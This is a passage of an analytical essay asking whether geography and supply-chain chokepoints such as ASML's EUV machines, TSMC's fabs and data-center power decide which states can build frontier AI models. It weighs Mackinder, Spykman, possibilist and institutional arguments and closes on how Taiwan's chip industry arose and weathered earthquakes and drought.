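# Do physical chokepoints determine which states can build frontier AI?

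## What it takes to build a frontier model, and how to test whether geography decides

Geographic determinism is the view that location, terrain and resources determine what a state can achieve. The British geographer Halford Mackinder gave its best-known modern statement in 1904, when he tied world power to control of the Eurasian interior. Critics favor possibilism, the view that geography sets limits and costs while people and institutions choose among the possibilities. The same disagreement now extends to artificial intelligence. A frontier model is an AI model at or near the best capability anyone has reached. Users receive it as software, but training one takes factories, machines, minerals, gases and a lot of electricity, and the world depends on one or two suppliers for several of these. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026) argue in *The Compute Coalition* that AI infrastructure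 will shape the global balance of power.

A chokepoint is a place, firm or product that a needed supply must pass through and that nobody can replace quickly. The determinist claim about AI is that chokepoints determine which states can build frontier models. Testing it requires knowing how these models are built and what counts as a state being able to build one.

### From quartz to a trained model

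The chain starts with quartz, an abundant mineral of silicon and oxygen. Smelters heat it with carbon to free the silicon, and chemical plants purify the silicon until almost nothing else remains. Few plants can reach the required purity. Wafer makers then melt the purified silicon, pull a single large crystal out of the melt and saw it into thin discs, called wafers, that are 300 millimetres across.

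A design company works out the chip's circuit. For AI, it designs an accelerator, a chip built for AI's arithmetic, which is largely multiplying big tables of numbers. The American company Nvidia has more than 80% of the accelerator market, according to *Relative AI Computational Power* (2026), a briefing from the bank MUFG. Nvidia owns no chip factories, so it sends its designs to other companies to manufacture.

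The Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all leading AI chips in its fabs, factories that build chips on silicon wafers. Machines lay a thin film on the wafer, print a pattern on it, etch away the unwanted parts and begin again. A wafer goes through many hundreds of such steps over several months. Throughout, the fab needs steady electricity, very pure water and industrial gases such as helium, which carries heat away from the wafer.

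The printing step limits how small the transistors can be. A lithography machine projects a pattern of light onto a light-sensitive coating, and shorter wavelengths print finer lines. The most advanced chips need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which uses light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. The machine makes this light by firing a laser at droplets of molten tin. Air and glass absorb the light, so the machine works in a vacuum and steers the beam with mirrors. ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only company that sells EUV machines. Older machines that use longer wavelengths can approach the same dimensions by printing one layer several times, but this is slower and spoils more chips.

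To turn a finished wafer into accelerators, a packaging plant has to mount each processor beside high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that supply data fast enough to keep the processor busy. The South Korean companies SK Hynix and Samsung and the American company Micron make nearly all HBM. 何 (2026), in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, reports from Taipei that almost every advanced AI chip is packaged in Taiwan. A shortage of processors, memory or packaging capacity will hold up the finished product, so the research group Epoch AI warns in its *AI chip components documentation* that chip counts alone do not show which part of the chain limits production.

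Assemblers then put the accelerators into servers, the servers into racks, and the racks into a data center. Nearly all the electricity that enters a chip leaves it as heat, so the building needs enough cooling to match its power supply. It also needs a very fast internal network. In a training run, many thousands of chips work for weeks or months on pieces of one calculation, which adjusts the model's internal numbers until it predicts its training data well. The chips must exchange results constantly, so developers crowd them onto one campus.

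Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, divide the AI supply chain into 14 layers and 137 elements, and separate where companies have their headquarters from where production happens. Swiss companies hold nine positions in the chain, while Swiss territory hosts one. Vietnamese companies hold one position, while Vietnam's territory hosts four. Liu and Turobov point out that neither kind of connection amounts to government control, so a state may not be able to close a chokepoint on its own territory.

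A large market share does not by itself create a chokepoint. Nvidia has an 80% share, but Google designs its own accelerators, called TPUs. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, Google has about a quarter of the world's compute (the processing capacity that trains and runs AI models), most of it on TPUs. By contrast, ASML has no comparable rival in EUV, and TSMC makes both Google's and Nvidia's chips.

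### The size of one site

OpenAI's campus in Abilene, Texas, is a good example of the end of the chain. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, as of 1 November 2026 it has eight buildings, 824 megawatts of power capacity for its computers and a capital cost of $31.2 billion. Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* lists 302,400 Nvidia B300 chips on the site. The first two buildings hold about 50,000 older B200s each, so the site has about 400,000 accelerators in total, at roughly $77,000 of capital each.

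Cooling and other overhead add 20 to 40 percent to the 824 megawatts, by the rule of thumb in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, which brings the campus to about a gigawatt. For comparison, the city of San Diego draws around 800 megawatts on average. The data center figures are estimates from satellite images, permits and company statements, and Epoch AI expects about four in five of its power figures to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

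Crews began clearing the land in Abilene at the end of May 2024. The first building was running sixteen months later, and Epoch AI estimates twenty-nine months for the whole campus. That is quick for a project this expensive, and it makes the data center one of the faster parts of the supply chain to add, if chips and power are available.

Because chips differ so much, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, multiples of the output of Nvidia's H100 chip. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) count a B200 or B300 as about 2.5 H100-equivalents and Huawei's Ascend 910C as about 0.76. The Abilene site has 1.02 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI identifies the largest site in the world as SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, with 1.48 million H100-equivalents and 1,246 megawatts of power.

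The record for the largest system doesn't last long. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) covers about 500 systems, the largest of which, as of March 2025, was the first Colossus, with 200,000 chips, 300 megawatts and $7 billion of hardware. (The Abilene figure is for the whole site, so the two costs aren't exactly comparable.) Epoch AI calculates that the compute of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Pilz and colleagues extended their own, slightly slower trend to 2030 and projected a system that would have two million chips, cost $200 billion in hardware and need 9 gigawatts. They thought industry could probably find the chips and the money, but 9 gigawatts is more than any existing industrial site uses. They expected that companies might respond by splitting a training run across several locations, which would make a frontier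 model less dependent on any one place.

### Which states build frontier models

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* covers five of the world's top developers: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI. All are American or American-owned, though DeepMind is based in London. China has more contenders and no settled leader. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, describes a changing group of dozens of labs, of which DeepSeek is the best known abroad.

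Epoch AI combines models' results on many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Every model at the top of that index since 2023 has come from the United States. Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with gaps ranging from four to fourteen months.

However, a lag in months depends on how it is measured. Developers release models at irregular intervals and the scores seldom match, so, as scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, an analyst can measure from the nearest frontier model above the trailing model, from the nearest one below it, or between two fitted trend lines. In 2026 the best open-weight models, whose developers publish them for anyone to run, have trailed the best closed ones by 8 index points, which Epoch AI equates to four months. But on a trend that Epoch AI fitted separately, the frontier has risen by 14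 points a year since September 2024, and at that pace 8 points is about seven months. The estimates may differ because the frontier climbed faster in 2026 than the fitted line.

Percentages are a worse measure of the gap. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-run China Daily, put the performance gap at around 3 percent in October, the lowest on record. Seven weeks later, Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind. The two claims need not conflict. On the Epoch index, where a leading model of December 2025 scored about 152, a gap of 3 percent would be four or five points, or about four months of progress.

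For this test, a state can build frontier AI if a developer based there has trained a model that matches the world's best from no more than twelve months earlier. The cutoff is a judgment call, and it affects which states pass. At six months, only the United States would pass, based on average lags. At twelve, China also passes, except when its lag was widest. Twelve months allows for measurement uncertainty without letting every state pass. Poleg, in *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated*, finds that the United States and China account for nearly all the estimated compute behind frontier models in Epoch AI's database, so any third state would have had very little compute to train one.

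A state can also pass the test without being self-sufficient. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) split Chinese capability into a part that comes from domestic compute, talent and data and a part that derives from the United States. The American part includes smuggled chips and distillation, which means training a model on the output of a stronger one. If they are right that distillation matters a good deal, Chinese models may lag only slightly even while a chokepoint still constrains China.

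### Where the compute is

*Compute North vs. Compute South*, by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, is the oldest of the useful maps, from October 2023. They used the websites of six American and Chinese cloud companies to list every "region", or cluster of data centers, that customers could rent. They found 187 regions in 39 countries, 30 of which offered GPUs, the type of accelerator that Nvidia sells. They called countries with chips suited to training the Compute North, countries whose older chips were more useful for running finished models the Compute South, and countries without any public cloud AI compute, which are most of the world, the Compute Desert.

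China had more regions with GPUs than the United States, 27 against 22. But it had none with the H100, the best chip of the day, which customers could rent in eight American regions and one Dutch one. American export controls, laws that forbid selling a product abroad or require a licence for it, explain China's older chips but not the older chips nearly everywhere else. Lehdonvirta and colleagues suggest that Nvidia's distribution was strongest at home, and that early American demand led to large American sites, which then attracted more demand. Neither explanation involves terrain. The census counts a region with a few hundred chips the same as one with fifty thousand, and it leaves out TPUs and private clusters.

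Pilz and colleagues weighted sites by performance instead. They estimated that, as of March 2025, the United States had 75% of the total and China 15%, with former supercomputing powers such as Japan, Germany and the UK playing marginal roles. Their dataset covers only 10 to 20% of world capacity, though they consider the distribution broadly representative. But Federal Reserve (2026) staff, who drew on Epoch AI's data, treat the Chinese numbers as lower bounds because so much of China's infrastructure is not publicly visible.

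Newer figures come from customs records, so they don't depend on finding each building. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. Using the same data, 何 reports that the American share of new compute rose to 78% in the first half of 2026. China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number, but they are weaker ones. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, a range wide enough to change China's share noticeably.

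A chip can be located in one country, owned by a company in a second and used by a developer in a third. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) own over 70% of global AI compute, and some of the large sites it tracks outside the United States are in Johor, Malaysia. A developer can also rent computing capacity in another country over the network, which is known as remote access. A state may therefore have many data centers but no company that trains large models, or the reverse.

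### Three claims and four questions

People who argue that a chokepoint decides who builds frontier AI may mean one of three things. They may mean that it is necessary, so that no state can build a frontier model without access to it. A single state that did so would refute this. They may mean that it is sufficient, so that any state that holds it can build a frontier model. The Netherlands and Taiwan count against this, since they have ASML and TSMC but no developer near the frontier. Or they may mean only that losing access adds cost and delay. This is the easiest claim to defend, because almost any disruption adds some of either, but it is of little use without an estimate of how much.

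A delay may be a minor setback for a state or may lastingly exclude it, depending on how long the delay is. If the largest site keeps doubling its compute every seven months, a state that obtains today's record site two years late will have about a tenth of the leader's compute when the site switches on. Whether it can still come within twelve months of the best model then depends on how far better methods can make up for having less hardware.

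Four questions sort the cases:

1. Did nature place the chokepoint, or did people build it? Gas fields and straits are where they are. A lithography company could have grown up elsewhere. Many cases are mixed, since ore has a fixed location but a refinery can stand wherever someone will pay for it and tolerate the waste. Only the natural part supports determinism in the classical sense.
2. What happened when someone cut the supply, or when it ran scarce? An actual closure is far better evidence than a threat or a forecast.
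3. How long did substitution take, and what did it cost? Stockpiles, smuggling, older machines and remote access all count as substitutes.
4. Did the episode change which states build frontier models, by the twelve-month measure? Higher prices and late deliveries do not count unless they push a state across that line.

A government that loses access to foreign chips usually starts spending heavily on domestic ones, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the closure from the effect of the response. The fourth question also has a timing problem, because a wafer spends months in the fab and the chip must then be packaged, shipped and installed before any training run can use it. A supply failure in 2026 may not affect that year's models, so any verdict on so recent a disruption has to be provisional.

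## The case for geography and the case against it, from 1904 to now

Most of the writers whom critics call geographic determinists thought geography was the most important of several causes, but they gave different reasons. Some of those reasons apply better than others to chip factories and data centers.

### Sea power, the pivot and the rimland

Alfred Thayer Mahan, an American naval officer, tried to explain in *The Influence of Sea Power upon History* (1890) how nations come to rule the oceans. He listed six conditions: a country's position, the shape of its land and coast, the extent of its territory, the size of its population, the character of its people, and the character of its government. He thought "natural conditions" had counted for more than the foresight of governments, though he allowed that individuals had sometimes changed the outcome a good deal. His natural conditions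 include the size and character of the population, so the claim covers more than geography.

Mahan thought geography affected sea power largely through cost. An island state has no land border to defend, so it can spend on ships what France and the Netherlands had to spend on armies. The same feature could help or hurt a country, depending on its population. A long coast with deep rivers is an asset to a large seafaring population, but in the American Civil War the South had too few people to hold its coast, and Union gunboats used the rivers to get inland.

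Mackinder (1904), in *The Geographical Pivot of History*, looked at the land instead. Ships cannot reach some 9 million of the 21 million square miles of Europe and Asia from the ocean, because the rivers in the center and north run into the frozen Arctic or into salt lakes. Horsemen could cross this area easily, and for a thousand years nomads rode out of it to attack the settled countries around its edge. The sea route around Africa then gave the advantage to Europe's ships, but Mackinder thought railways were about to return it to the interior.

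He gave his reasoning as a sum. Workers usually handle seaborne goods four times, at the factory, at each of two wharves and at an inland warehouse. They handle goods that go all the way by rail only twice. Let *h* be the cost of one handling, *s* the sea freight and *r* the rail freight per mile, and take a town that lies *c* miles by rail from the nearest port and *d* miles by rail from the factory. The two routes cost the same when

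4*h* + *s* + *rc* = 2*h* + *rd*

The ship is therefore cheaper wherever *d* exceeds *c* by more than (2*h* + *s*)/*r* miles. Cheaper railways raise this threshold and shrink the area that ships can serve. Mackinder expected railways to cover Asia within the century and a vast economy to develop in the interior, out of reach of ocean trade. Russia already held most of the region. If it also expanded over the edges of the continent, perhaps in alliance with Germany, it could use the continent's resources to build fleets, he wrote, and "the empire of the world would then be in sight".

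Mackinder put the general claim more cautiously: "Man and not nature initiates, but nature in large measure controls." The balance of power, he wrote, also depends on the numbers, equipment and organization of the competing peoples. He built his formula on geography because geographical quantities are easier to measure and change less. He cared about size as well as position. According to American Diplomacy's *Mackinder's World* (2000), he thought powers with "the resources of half continents", meaning Russia and the United States, threatened Britain's lead.

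After the First World War, Mackinder's *Democratic Ideals and Reality* (1919) called the region the Heartland and enlarged it to include the basins of the Baltic and Black Seas, which land powers had closed to enemy navies. He argued that whoever ruled Eastern Europe would command the Heartland, then the "World-Island" of Europe, Asia and Africa, and then the world. In the preface he mentions a 1905 article in which he had proposed manpower as a measure of national strength.

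Nicholas Spykman, a political scientist at Yale, thought Mackinder had picked the wrong region. In *The Geography of the Peace*, published in 1944 after his death, he argued that the Heartland had poor transport and too little industry. He thought power lay instead in what he called the rimland, the populous coastal belt from Western Europe through the Middle East and India to China.

In an earlier article, *Geography and Foreign Policy, I*, Spykman (1938) called geography the most fundamental factor in a state's policy "because it is the most permanent", outlasting ministers and dictators. He denied that this made him a determinist, since geography conditions policy without determining it. Size, he argued, gives a state only potential strength. A larger territory is more likely to contain varied resources, but since the Industrial Revolution a state has also needed industry that can use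 them.

Permanence is a weak reason for ranking a cause first. Something that never changes cannot, by itself, explain why one state rises while another falls, and its effects can be temporary. One of Spykman's examples was the winter ice that blocked the ports of the St. Lawrence. The ice still forms, but ships have reached Montreal all winter since 1964 because shipowners strengthened their hulls and Canada sent icebreakers.

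### Gray, Kaplan and Marshall

In *Inescapable Geography* (1999), the British-American strategist Colin Gray argued that all strategy has to happen somewhere, and that new technologies bring geographical constraints of their own. Long-range missiles, for example, ended the protection that oceans had given the United States, but the shortest path from the Soviet Union crossed the Arctic, so the Americans built warning radars in Greenland and Alaska. Gray did not claim that position settles who wins. The American journalist Robert Kaplan made a similar argument in *The Revenge of Geography* (2012), using the French sociologist Raymond Aron's phrase "probabilistic determinism" to mean that terrain makes some outcomes more likely but leaves people room to choose.

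*Rethinking Geopolitics* (2023) makes the academic case for geography, arguing that much research on foreign policy and grand strategy still rests on the premise that geography affects how states behave. That premise is hard to dispute, but it is much weaker than the claim that geography decides which states succeed.

In *The geography of AI*, Marshall (2026), a British journalist best known for the book *Prisoners of Geography*, applies the tradition to AI. He writes that a state is helped to become an AI power by room to build, plenty of water and electricity, a reliable grid, political stability, well-educated people, dependable sources of critical minerals, and closeness to undersea cable hubs. A cool climate also helps. Developing countries seldom have many of these, so he expects the gap between them and advanced countries to persist or grow. Landlocked countries start at a disadvantage.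 South Korea and Singapore are trying to build their own language models, but he doubts that many others have the geography, politics, education and money to do the same. Geography determined where the coal and oil were, he writes, and now it "partially determines" which modern technological states become AI powers.

How big a concession "partially" is depends on which items count as geography. Land, water and climate do, and minerals do in part, but people built the grids, cable landings, universities and stable governments. The list omits chips, although two of the narrowest points in AI's supply chain are ASML's machines and TSMC's chips. Marshall could answer that a state can buy chips but not a river, which is reasonable as long as someone will sell it the chips.

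### Industry, invention and choice

Leo Amery, then a journalist at The Times and later a Cabinet minister, raised a serious objection on the night Mackinder read his paper, in a discussion that the Royal Geographical Society printed with it. He said that states had very rarely risen to great power by one kind of mobility alone. The Romans had to become a sea power to beat Carthage, and the Turks, who began as a steppe people, for a time had the leading navy in the Mediterranean. Less than six weeks after the Wright brothers' first powered flight, Amery expected aircraft to join ships and railways sooner or later. He said that much of the geographical distribution would then lose its importance, and that "the successful powers will be those who have the greatest industrial basis", whether they lived on an island or in the middle of a continent. He predicted that people with industrial power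 and the power of invention and science would defeat everyone else.

Mackinder replied that he "absolutely" agreed about the industrial basis of sea power, and he thought Siberia and European Russia could supply it. The two men disagreed mainly about whether the location of industry matters. Amery thought a strong enough industrial state would win wherever it was, while Mackinder thought a state that held the middle of the continent could draw on more resources than its rivals and move armies that no navy could carry. Mackinder also said that he meant to make "a geographical formula into which you could fit any political balance", not to predict a great future for any country. A formula that fits every balance of power is defective as a theory, because no case could show it to be wrong.

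Five days after the lecture, The Spectator (1904) printed an unsigned reply disputing the transport calculation. It argued that if transit by land improves, so does transit by sea. In the equation, railways gain ground only if *r* falls by enough to outweigh any fall in *s* and *h*. Larger ships have since cut *s*, and shipping containers, which cranes move from ship to truck without unpacking, have cut *h* to a fraction of what it was. The writer also doubted that Russia could ever fill Northern Asia with industrial workers, and distrusted political prophecy because "some new factor always comes in to upset all calculations", citing Japan, whose strength Russia had not expected. Russia and Japan went to war nine days after the reply appeared, and Japan won.

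French scholars objected to the idea of geographical necessity itself. The geographer Paul Vidal de la Blache began this opposition around 1900, and the historian Lucien Febvre named the school possibilism in a 1922 book that appeared in English as *A Geographical Introduction to History*. Febvre, whose main target was the German geographer Friedrich Ratzel, held that an environment offers possibilities and that people choose which to use. Where Mahan had treated island life as a push toward the sea, Febvre described some islanders who became navigators and others who lived in isolation.

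Mackinder himself noted that the boundary between forest and steppe had once limited where Russians could settle, but that settlers had since cleared the forest, drained the marshes and ploughed the grassland until the boundary largely disappeared. In a footnote answering Febvre, Spykman wrote that geography does more than offer possibilities because it "demands that they be used", and that people are free only to use or modify them well or badly.

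Harold and Margaret Sprout, political scientists at Princeton, studied how things like mountain ranges and minerals could affect a government. In *Environmental factors in the study of international politics* (1957), they argued that surroundings affect a leader's decisions only as the leader perceives them, but affect the results of those decisions whether or not anyone perceives them. In December 1941, for example, the American commanders at Pearl Harbor did not know that a Japanese fleet was approaching, so the fleet greatly affected what happened next without affecting their orders. According to da Vinha, in *Charting Geographic Mental Maps in Foreign Policy Analysis*, few scholars studied the role of perception until a broader turn toward psychology in international relations.

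Officials can underestimate or overestimate a chokepoint. If they do not know that their country's fabs rely on one foreign supplier of a gas, they will not stockpile it, and a cutoff will still stop the fabs. If they overrate a threat, they may spend billions on a substitute that nobody needs.

Daniel Deudney, a political scientist at Johns Hopkins University, kept the physical environment as a cause but argued that its effects depend on technology. *Bounding Power* (2007) emphasizes "violence interdependence", people's capacity to do each other violent harm, which depends on terrain, distance and weapons together. The Atlantic, a real barrier to sailing ships, barely impedes a missile. Spykman's 1938 article unintentionally offers a test of this view. He put the effective radius of a bomber squadron at about 800 miles and concluded that Russia was the only European country whose vital industry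 lay beyond an enemy's reach. In 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile. The United States soon had its own, and Russia's size no longer protected its factories.

### Institutions and the record of rich and poor countries

Economists have argued over geography with more data than the strategists, though their question is why some countries are rich. Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and James Robinson studied 64 former colonies in *The Colonial Origins of Comparative Development* (2001). Good institutions may make a country rich, but wealth may also produce good institutions, so they used the death rates of early European settlers to separate the two effects. Where malaria and yellow fever killed most settlers, Europeans tended to set up regimes for extracting wealth. Where settlers survived, they tended to bring property rights and limits on government. Deaths two centuries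 ago should affect income now mainly through the institutions that followed.

On that assumption, raising Nigeria's institutions to the level of Chile's could raise Nigerian incomes as much as sevenfold in the long run. Once the three economists controlled for institutions, distance from the equator had no clear effect. In *Reversal of Fortune* (2002) they added that, among places that Europeans colonized, those that were relatively rich in 1500 are relatively poor today. Their geography had not changed, so geography alone cannot explain the reversal.

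Jeffrey Sachs, the leading economist on the geography side, replied in *Institutions Don't Rule* (2003). He estimated that malaria lowers incomes directly, even after allowing for institutions. To avoid confusing cause and effect, he used a measure of how well a region's climate and mosquitoes suit the disease. David Albouy (2012) later criticized the settler data because 36 of the 64 countries had been assigned death rates from other countries. A simpler objection is that the institutional account begins with disease, which depends on climate.

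The best response to that objection is that even if geography once shaped institutions, people can still change them, which they can't do with latitude. Acemoglu and his colleagues point to Korea, where the North had more of the heavy industry when the peninsula was divided, yet by 2000 income per person was about sixteen times as high in the South. This result doesn't apply directly to AI, because it concerns average incomes over decades rather than a handful of companies at a technical frontier.

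In *Why Nations Fail* (2012), Acemoglu and Robinson also expected China's growth to peter out without political reform, because rulers who fear disruption tend to block it. China is a few months behind the frontier in AI, which is some evidence against that view but doesn't yet refute it, since most of the leading models still come from the United States.

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues that technologies useful across the whole economy, such as electricity, favor the state that spreads them most widely rather than the one that invents them. Spreading them takes institutions that train large numbers of ordinary engineers and connect them with industry. In the late nineteenth century Germany led in chemicals, but the United States trained more mechanical engineers, spread machine tools through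 its factories and became the leading economy. On this view, a state well behind the best AI model could gain more from AI than a state within twelve months of it.

### Possibilities have prices

A determinist can give up the claim of necessity and still have a good reply to Febvre. A dry country may be able to get water, but its rivals may get it for a tenth of the price, and that difference matters in a race. Suppose the compute at the largest AI site keeps doubling every seven months, two states have equal budgets and equally good methods, and one pays *k* times as much per unit of compute. That state's largest site will then trail by about 7 × log₂(*k*) months, which is seven months if it pays double and twelve if it pays about 3.3 times as much. The lag in models may be shorter or longer than the lag in hardware, but the calculation gives a rough idea of how large a geographical handicap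 has to be before it matters.

Expensive electricity falls well short of determining which states can build frontier AI. At an assumed $50 per megawatt-hour, a one-gigawatt campus like OpenAI's in Abilene uses about $440 million of electricity a year. Its $31 billion of capital, spread over five years, comes to more than $6 billion a year. Tripling the price of power would raise the combined annual cost by about 13 percent. A state has a much bigger problem if it cannot get a gigawatt to one place at any price, or has to wait years for it.

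The critics' best reply is that the list of important places keeps changing. Mackinder's interior mattered because of railways, and Spykman's distances mattered because of the range of bombers. The mountains were as permanent as both men said, but their importance depended on machines that engineers later replaced. A determinist who revises the list after each invention concedes Amery's point, unless the revised list can be used to predict which states will succeed.

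### Chokepoints that networks create

In *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman described a kind of power that fits neither the case for geography nor the case against it. The title refers to a state using its control over a hub in an economic network to watch other states or cut them off.

Their argument starts with how networks grow. A bank that wants to send payment instructions abroad joins the system that other banks already use, and each new member makes the system more attractive to the next. In a standard model from network science, a newcomer connects to an existing member *i* with probability *k*ᵢ / Σ*k*ⱼ, where *k*ᵢ is the number of links member *i* already has and the sum runs over all members. Members with an early lead gain new links fastest, and a few of them become hubs. This process requires no planning and depends very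 little on terrain.

A hub still sits in some state's jurisdiction. If that state has the laws and agencies to give the hub orders, it can use the hub to collect information from its traffic, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, or deny others access to it, which they call the chokepoint effect. Their main example is Swift, the Belgian cooperative that carries messages between banks. After the September 11 attacks, the US Treasury subpoenaed Swift's records, which it could do because Swift kept a data center in Virginia. In 2012 the European Union ordered Swift to disconnect sanctioned Iranian banks.

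This does not support determinism, because no natural feature of Belgium made it a center of world banking. It is also hard for possibilists to explain. Once a hub exists, an Iranian bank cannot choose to do without it, at least for some years, just as a landlocked country cannot choose to have a coast. Each cutoff weakens the hub's hold, however, by giving other states a reason to build a way around it.

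The theory fits chips less neatly than payments. A bank uses Swift because other banks do, whereas a chipmaker buys from ASML because no other company can make the machine. ASML's lead comes from decades of accumulated skill and specialized suppliers. These also favor whoever is already ahead, but a rival with enough money and time might overcome that lead without persuading the whole industry to switch at once. Control of the chip supply chain is also divided, and Liu and Turobov's distinction between having a company on one's territory and being able to give it orders applies to every hub in the chain.

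### What each view predicts about AI

Apart from Marshall and Ding, these writers built their theories for other purposes, so the predictions below extend their arguments. "Within twelve months" refers to the test for whether a state can build frontier AI. "Quickly" means within about five years, roughly the time it takes to plan a fab, build it and reach volume production. Both cutoffs are judgment calls.

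| View | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Geography decides | The states with the most land, energy, water and ore build frontier models | A well-endowed state that has tried stays out, or a poorly endowed one gets in |
| Geography conditions | Only large or resource-rich states come within twelve months, and losing a natural input can push one out | A small, resource-poor state trains a frontier model at home, or states that lose natural inputs keep their places |
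| Industry and technology decide | States with a strong industrial and scientific base get in wherever they are, and engineers quickly replace a missing natural input | A natural input stays irreplaceable for more than five years and keeps an industrial power out |
| Institutions decide | States with similar resources do very differently, and a state with closed political institutions cannot stay at the frontier | Such a state matches the leader for years through its own advances |
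| Networks decide | The state with legal control of a hub can set others back at once, and loses that power as they build around it | A cutoff has no effect, or the target is no closer to escaping after years of heavy spending |

Ding's theory is not in the table because a count of frontier models cannot test it. He would look at how widely a country's firms use AI, regardless of who trained the models.

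Only the United States and China pass the twelve-month test, but this does little to show which view is right. Both have continental territories, which fits Mackinder and Spykman, and both have enormous industries and very many engineers, as Amery would expect. States with some of these advantages but not others are more useful for comparing the views, such as one with vast resources and a weak chip industry, or a small one that holds a hub.

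Closures provide a different kind of evidence, because which view they support depends on what caused the shortage. If a war cuts off a gas that comes from a few fields and a state's AI developers fall behind, that supports the conditioning view. If they fall behind because a government cuts off a machine, that supports Farrell and Newman. A determinist could claim the second case only by showing that the machine had to come from where it did.

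## Taiwan and the Netherlands: how the fabs and lithography machines came to be there

A company that chose a fab site by natural advantages alone would probably not pick Taiwan. According to *No Permits, No Fabs* (VerWey, 2021), a site needs a large plot, ground that doesn't shake, steady water and electricity, skilled people, good transport, and room nearby for suppliers. Taiwan has frequent earthquakes, imports nearly all its fuel and sometimes runs short of water. Yet when VerWey wrote, Taiwan had 92 percent of the world's most advanced foundry production. (A foundry is a fab that makes chips to other companies' designs.) Taiwan does much better on skilled people and suppliers, and it owes both largely to policy.

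### A factory for other companies' designs

In 1973 Taiwan's government founded the Industrial Technology Research Institute, and in 1976 the institute licensed a chipmaking process from the American company RCA. The process was years behind the best, but the deal included training in the United States for several dozen Taiwanese engineers. In 1980 the government opened a science park in Hsinchu, near two technical universities, with tax breaks for the companies that moved in. It also let many science graduates do research work in place of ordinary military service.

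In 1985 Taiwan's government recruited Morris Chang, who had spent 25 years at Texas Instruments, to run its Industrial Technology Research Institute. He founded TSMC two years later. According to the historian Chris Miller's *Chip War* (2022), Intel and Texas Instruments both declined to invest. The Taiwanese state put up about 48 percent of the capital, and the Dutch electronics company Philips took a 27.5 percent stake in exchange for money, production technology and patent licences. Ministers pressed wealthy Taiwanese families to provide most of the rest.

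At the time, a company that designed chips but owned no fab had to rent capacity from a chipmaker that often competed with it. The competitor could study the design, or delay the order when its own products were selling well. TSMC promised not to make chips of its own design. It could also pool the orders of many small customers to keep an expensive fab busy.

Volume has a second benefit, which matters a great deal for AI chips. In the simplest model of chip production, the share of chips that come out without a defect is

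*Y* = e^(−*AD*)

where *A* is the area of the chip and *D* is the average number of defects per unit of area. The processors in AI accelerators are close to the largest size that a lithography machine can print, about 8 square centimetres. At 0.1 defects per square centimetre, 45 percent of them are perfect. At 0.05, 67 percent are, so halving the defects yields about half as many good chips again from the same machines. (Designers add spare parts and sell some chips with a faulty section switched off, so the real difference is smaller.) Engineers reduce *D* by tracing faults back through hundreds of steps, and they learn faster the more wafers they run. The foundry with the most customers therefore tends to get better sooner, which attracts more customers.

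By 2025 TSMC had about 70 percent of the world's foundry revenue. *台积电法说会* (张, 2026), a report on TSMC's October earnings call, gives its revenue for the third quarter of 2026 as $46.7 billion and its gross margin as 66.4 percent. TSMC plans to spend $60 to $64 billion on new plants and equipment in 2026. A rival would have to spend as much for years without TSMC's customers to pay for it.

Suppliers of chemicals, parts and repairs set up near the fabs, and most of TSMC's Taiwanese sites are within two hours of each other by high-speed train. Chang has said that if a machine breaks at one in the morning, an American engineer will fix it the next day, while a Taiwanese engineer will fix it at two.

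Geography may explain why Taiwan wanted a chip industry. A determinist could argue that a crowded island with few minerals was bound to look for light, valuable products, and chips can be exported by air. But many other resource-poor countries wanted a similar industry, and few of them got one.

### Earthquakes, imported fuel and the 2021 drought

Earthquakes in Taiwan have cost TSMC money, but it has so far kept its market position. A magnitude 7.6 earthquake in September 1999 killed about 2,400 people and cut power to the Hsinchu fabs, which lost a week or more of production. After the strongest earthquake since then, in April 2024, TSMC had more than 70 percent of its equipment working again within ten hours. A smaller one in January 2025 ruined wafers at its fabs in southern Taiwan and cost the company about NT$5.3 billion ($160 million), a tiny part of its annual profit.

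These losses are small because TSMC anchors its machines and builds its fabs to absorb shaking, but none of the recent earthquakes struck directly beneath its main sites. *Chips and Chokepoints* (Regan, 2026) reports that Miller, in a February lecture, still counted a devastating earthquake in Taiwan among the chief dangers to the world's chip supply.

Electricity is a bigger worry. Taiwan imports more than 95 percent of its energy, and fabs run day and night. VerWey cites an estimate that TSMC alone used 7.7 percent of the island's industrial electricity in 2017. The trouble in the Strait of Hormuz in 2026 tested Taiwan's supplies of gas and helium. But domestic fuel does not guarantee a steady supply of electricity. In February 2021 the grid failed in Texas, which produces more natural gas than any other American state, and Samsung, NXP and Infineon's chip factories there stopped for several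 weeks. Samsung alone lost over $270 million.

The 2021 drought tested Taiwan most directly. The island gets more than twice the world's average rainfall over land, but its rivers are short and steep, so most of the water soon reaches the sea. It relies on typhoons to fill its reservoirs. In 2020, no typhoon made landfall for the first time in 56 years, and by spring 2021 several reservoirs in the center and south were below 10 percent of capacity.

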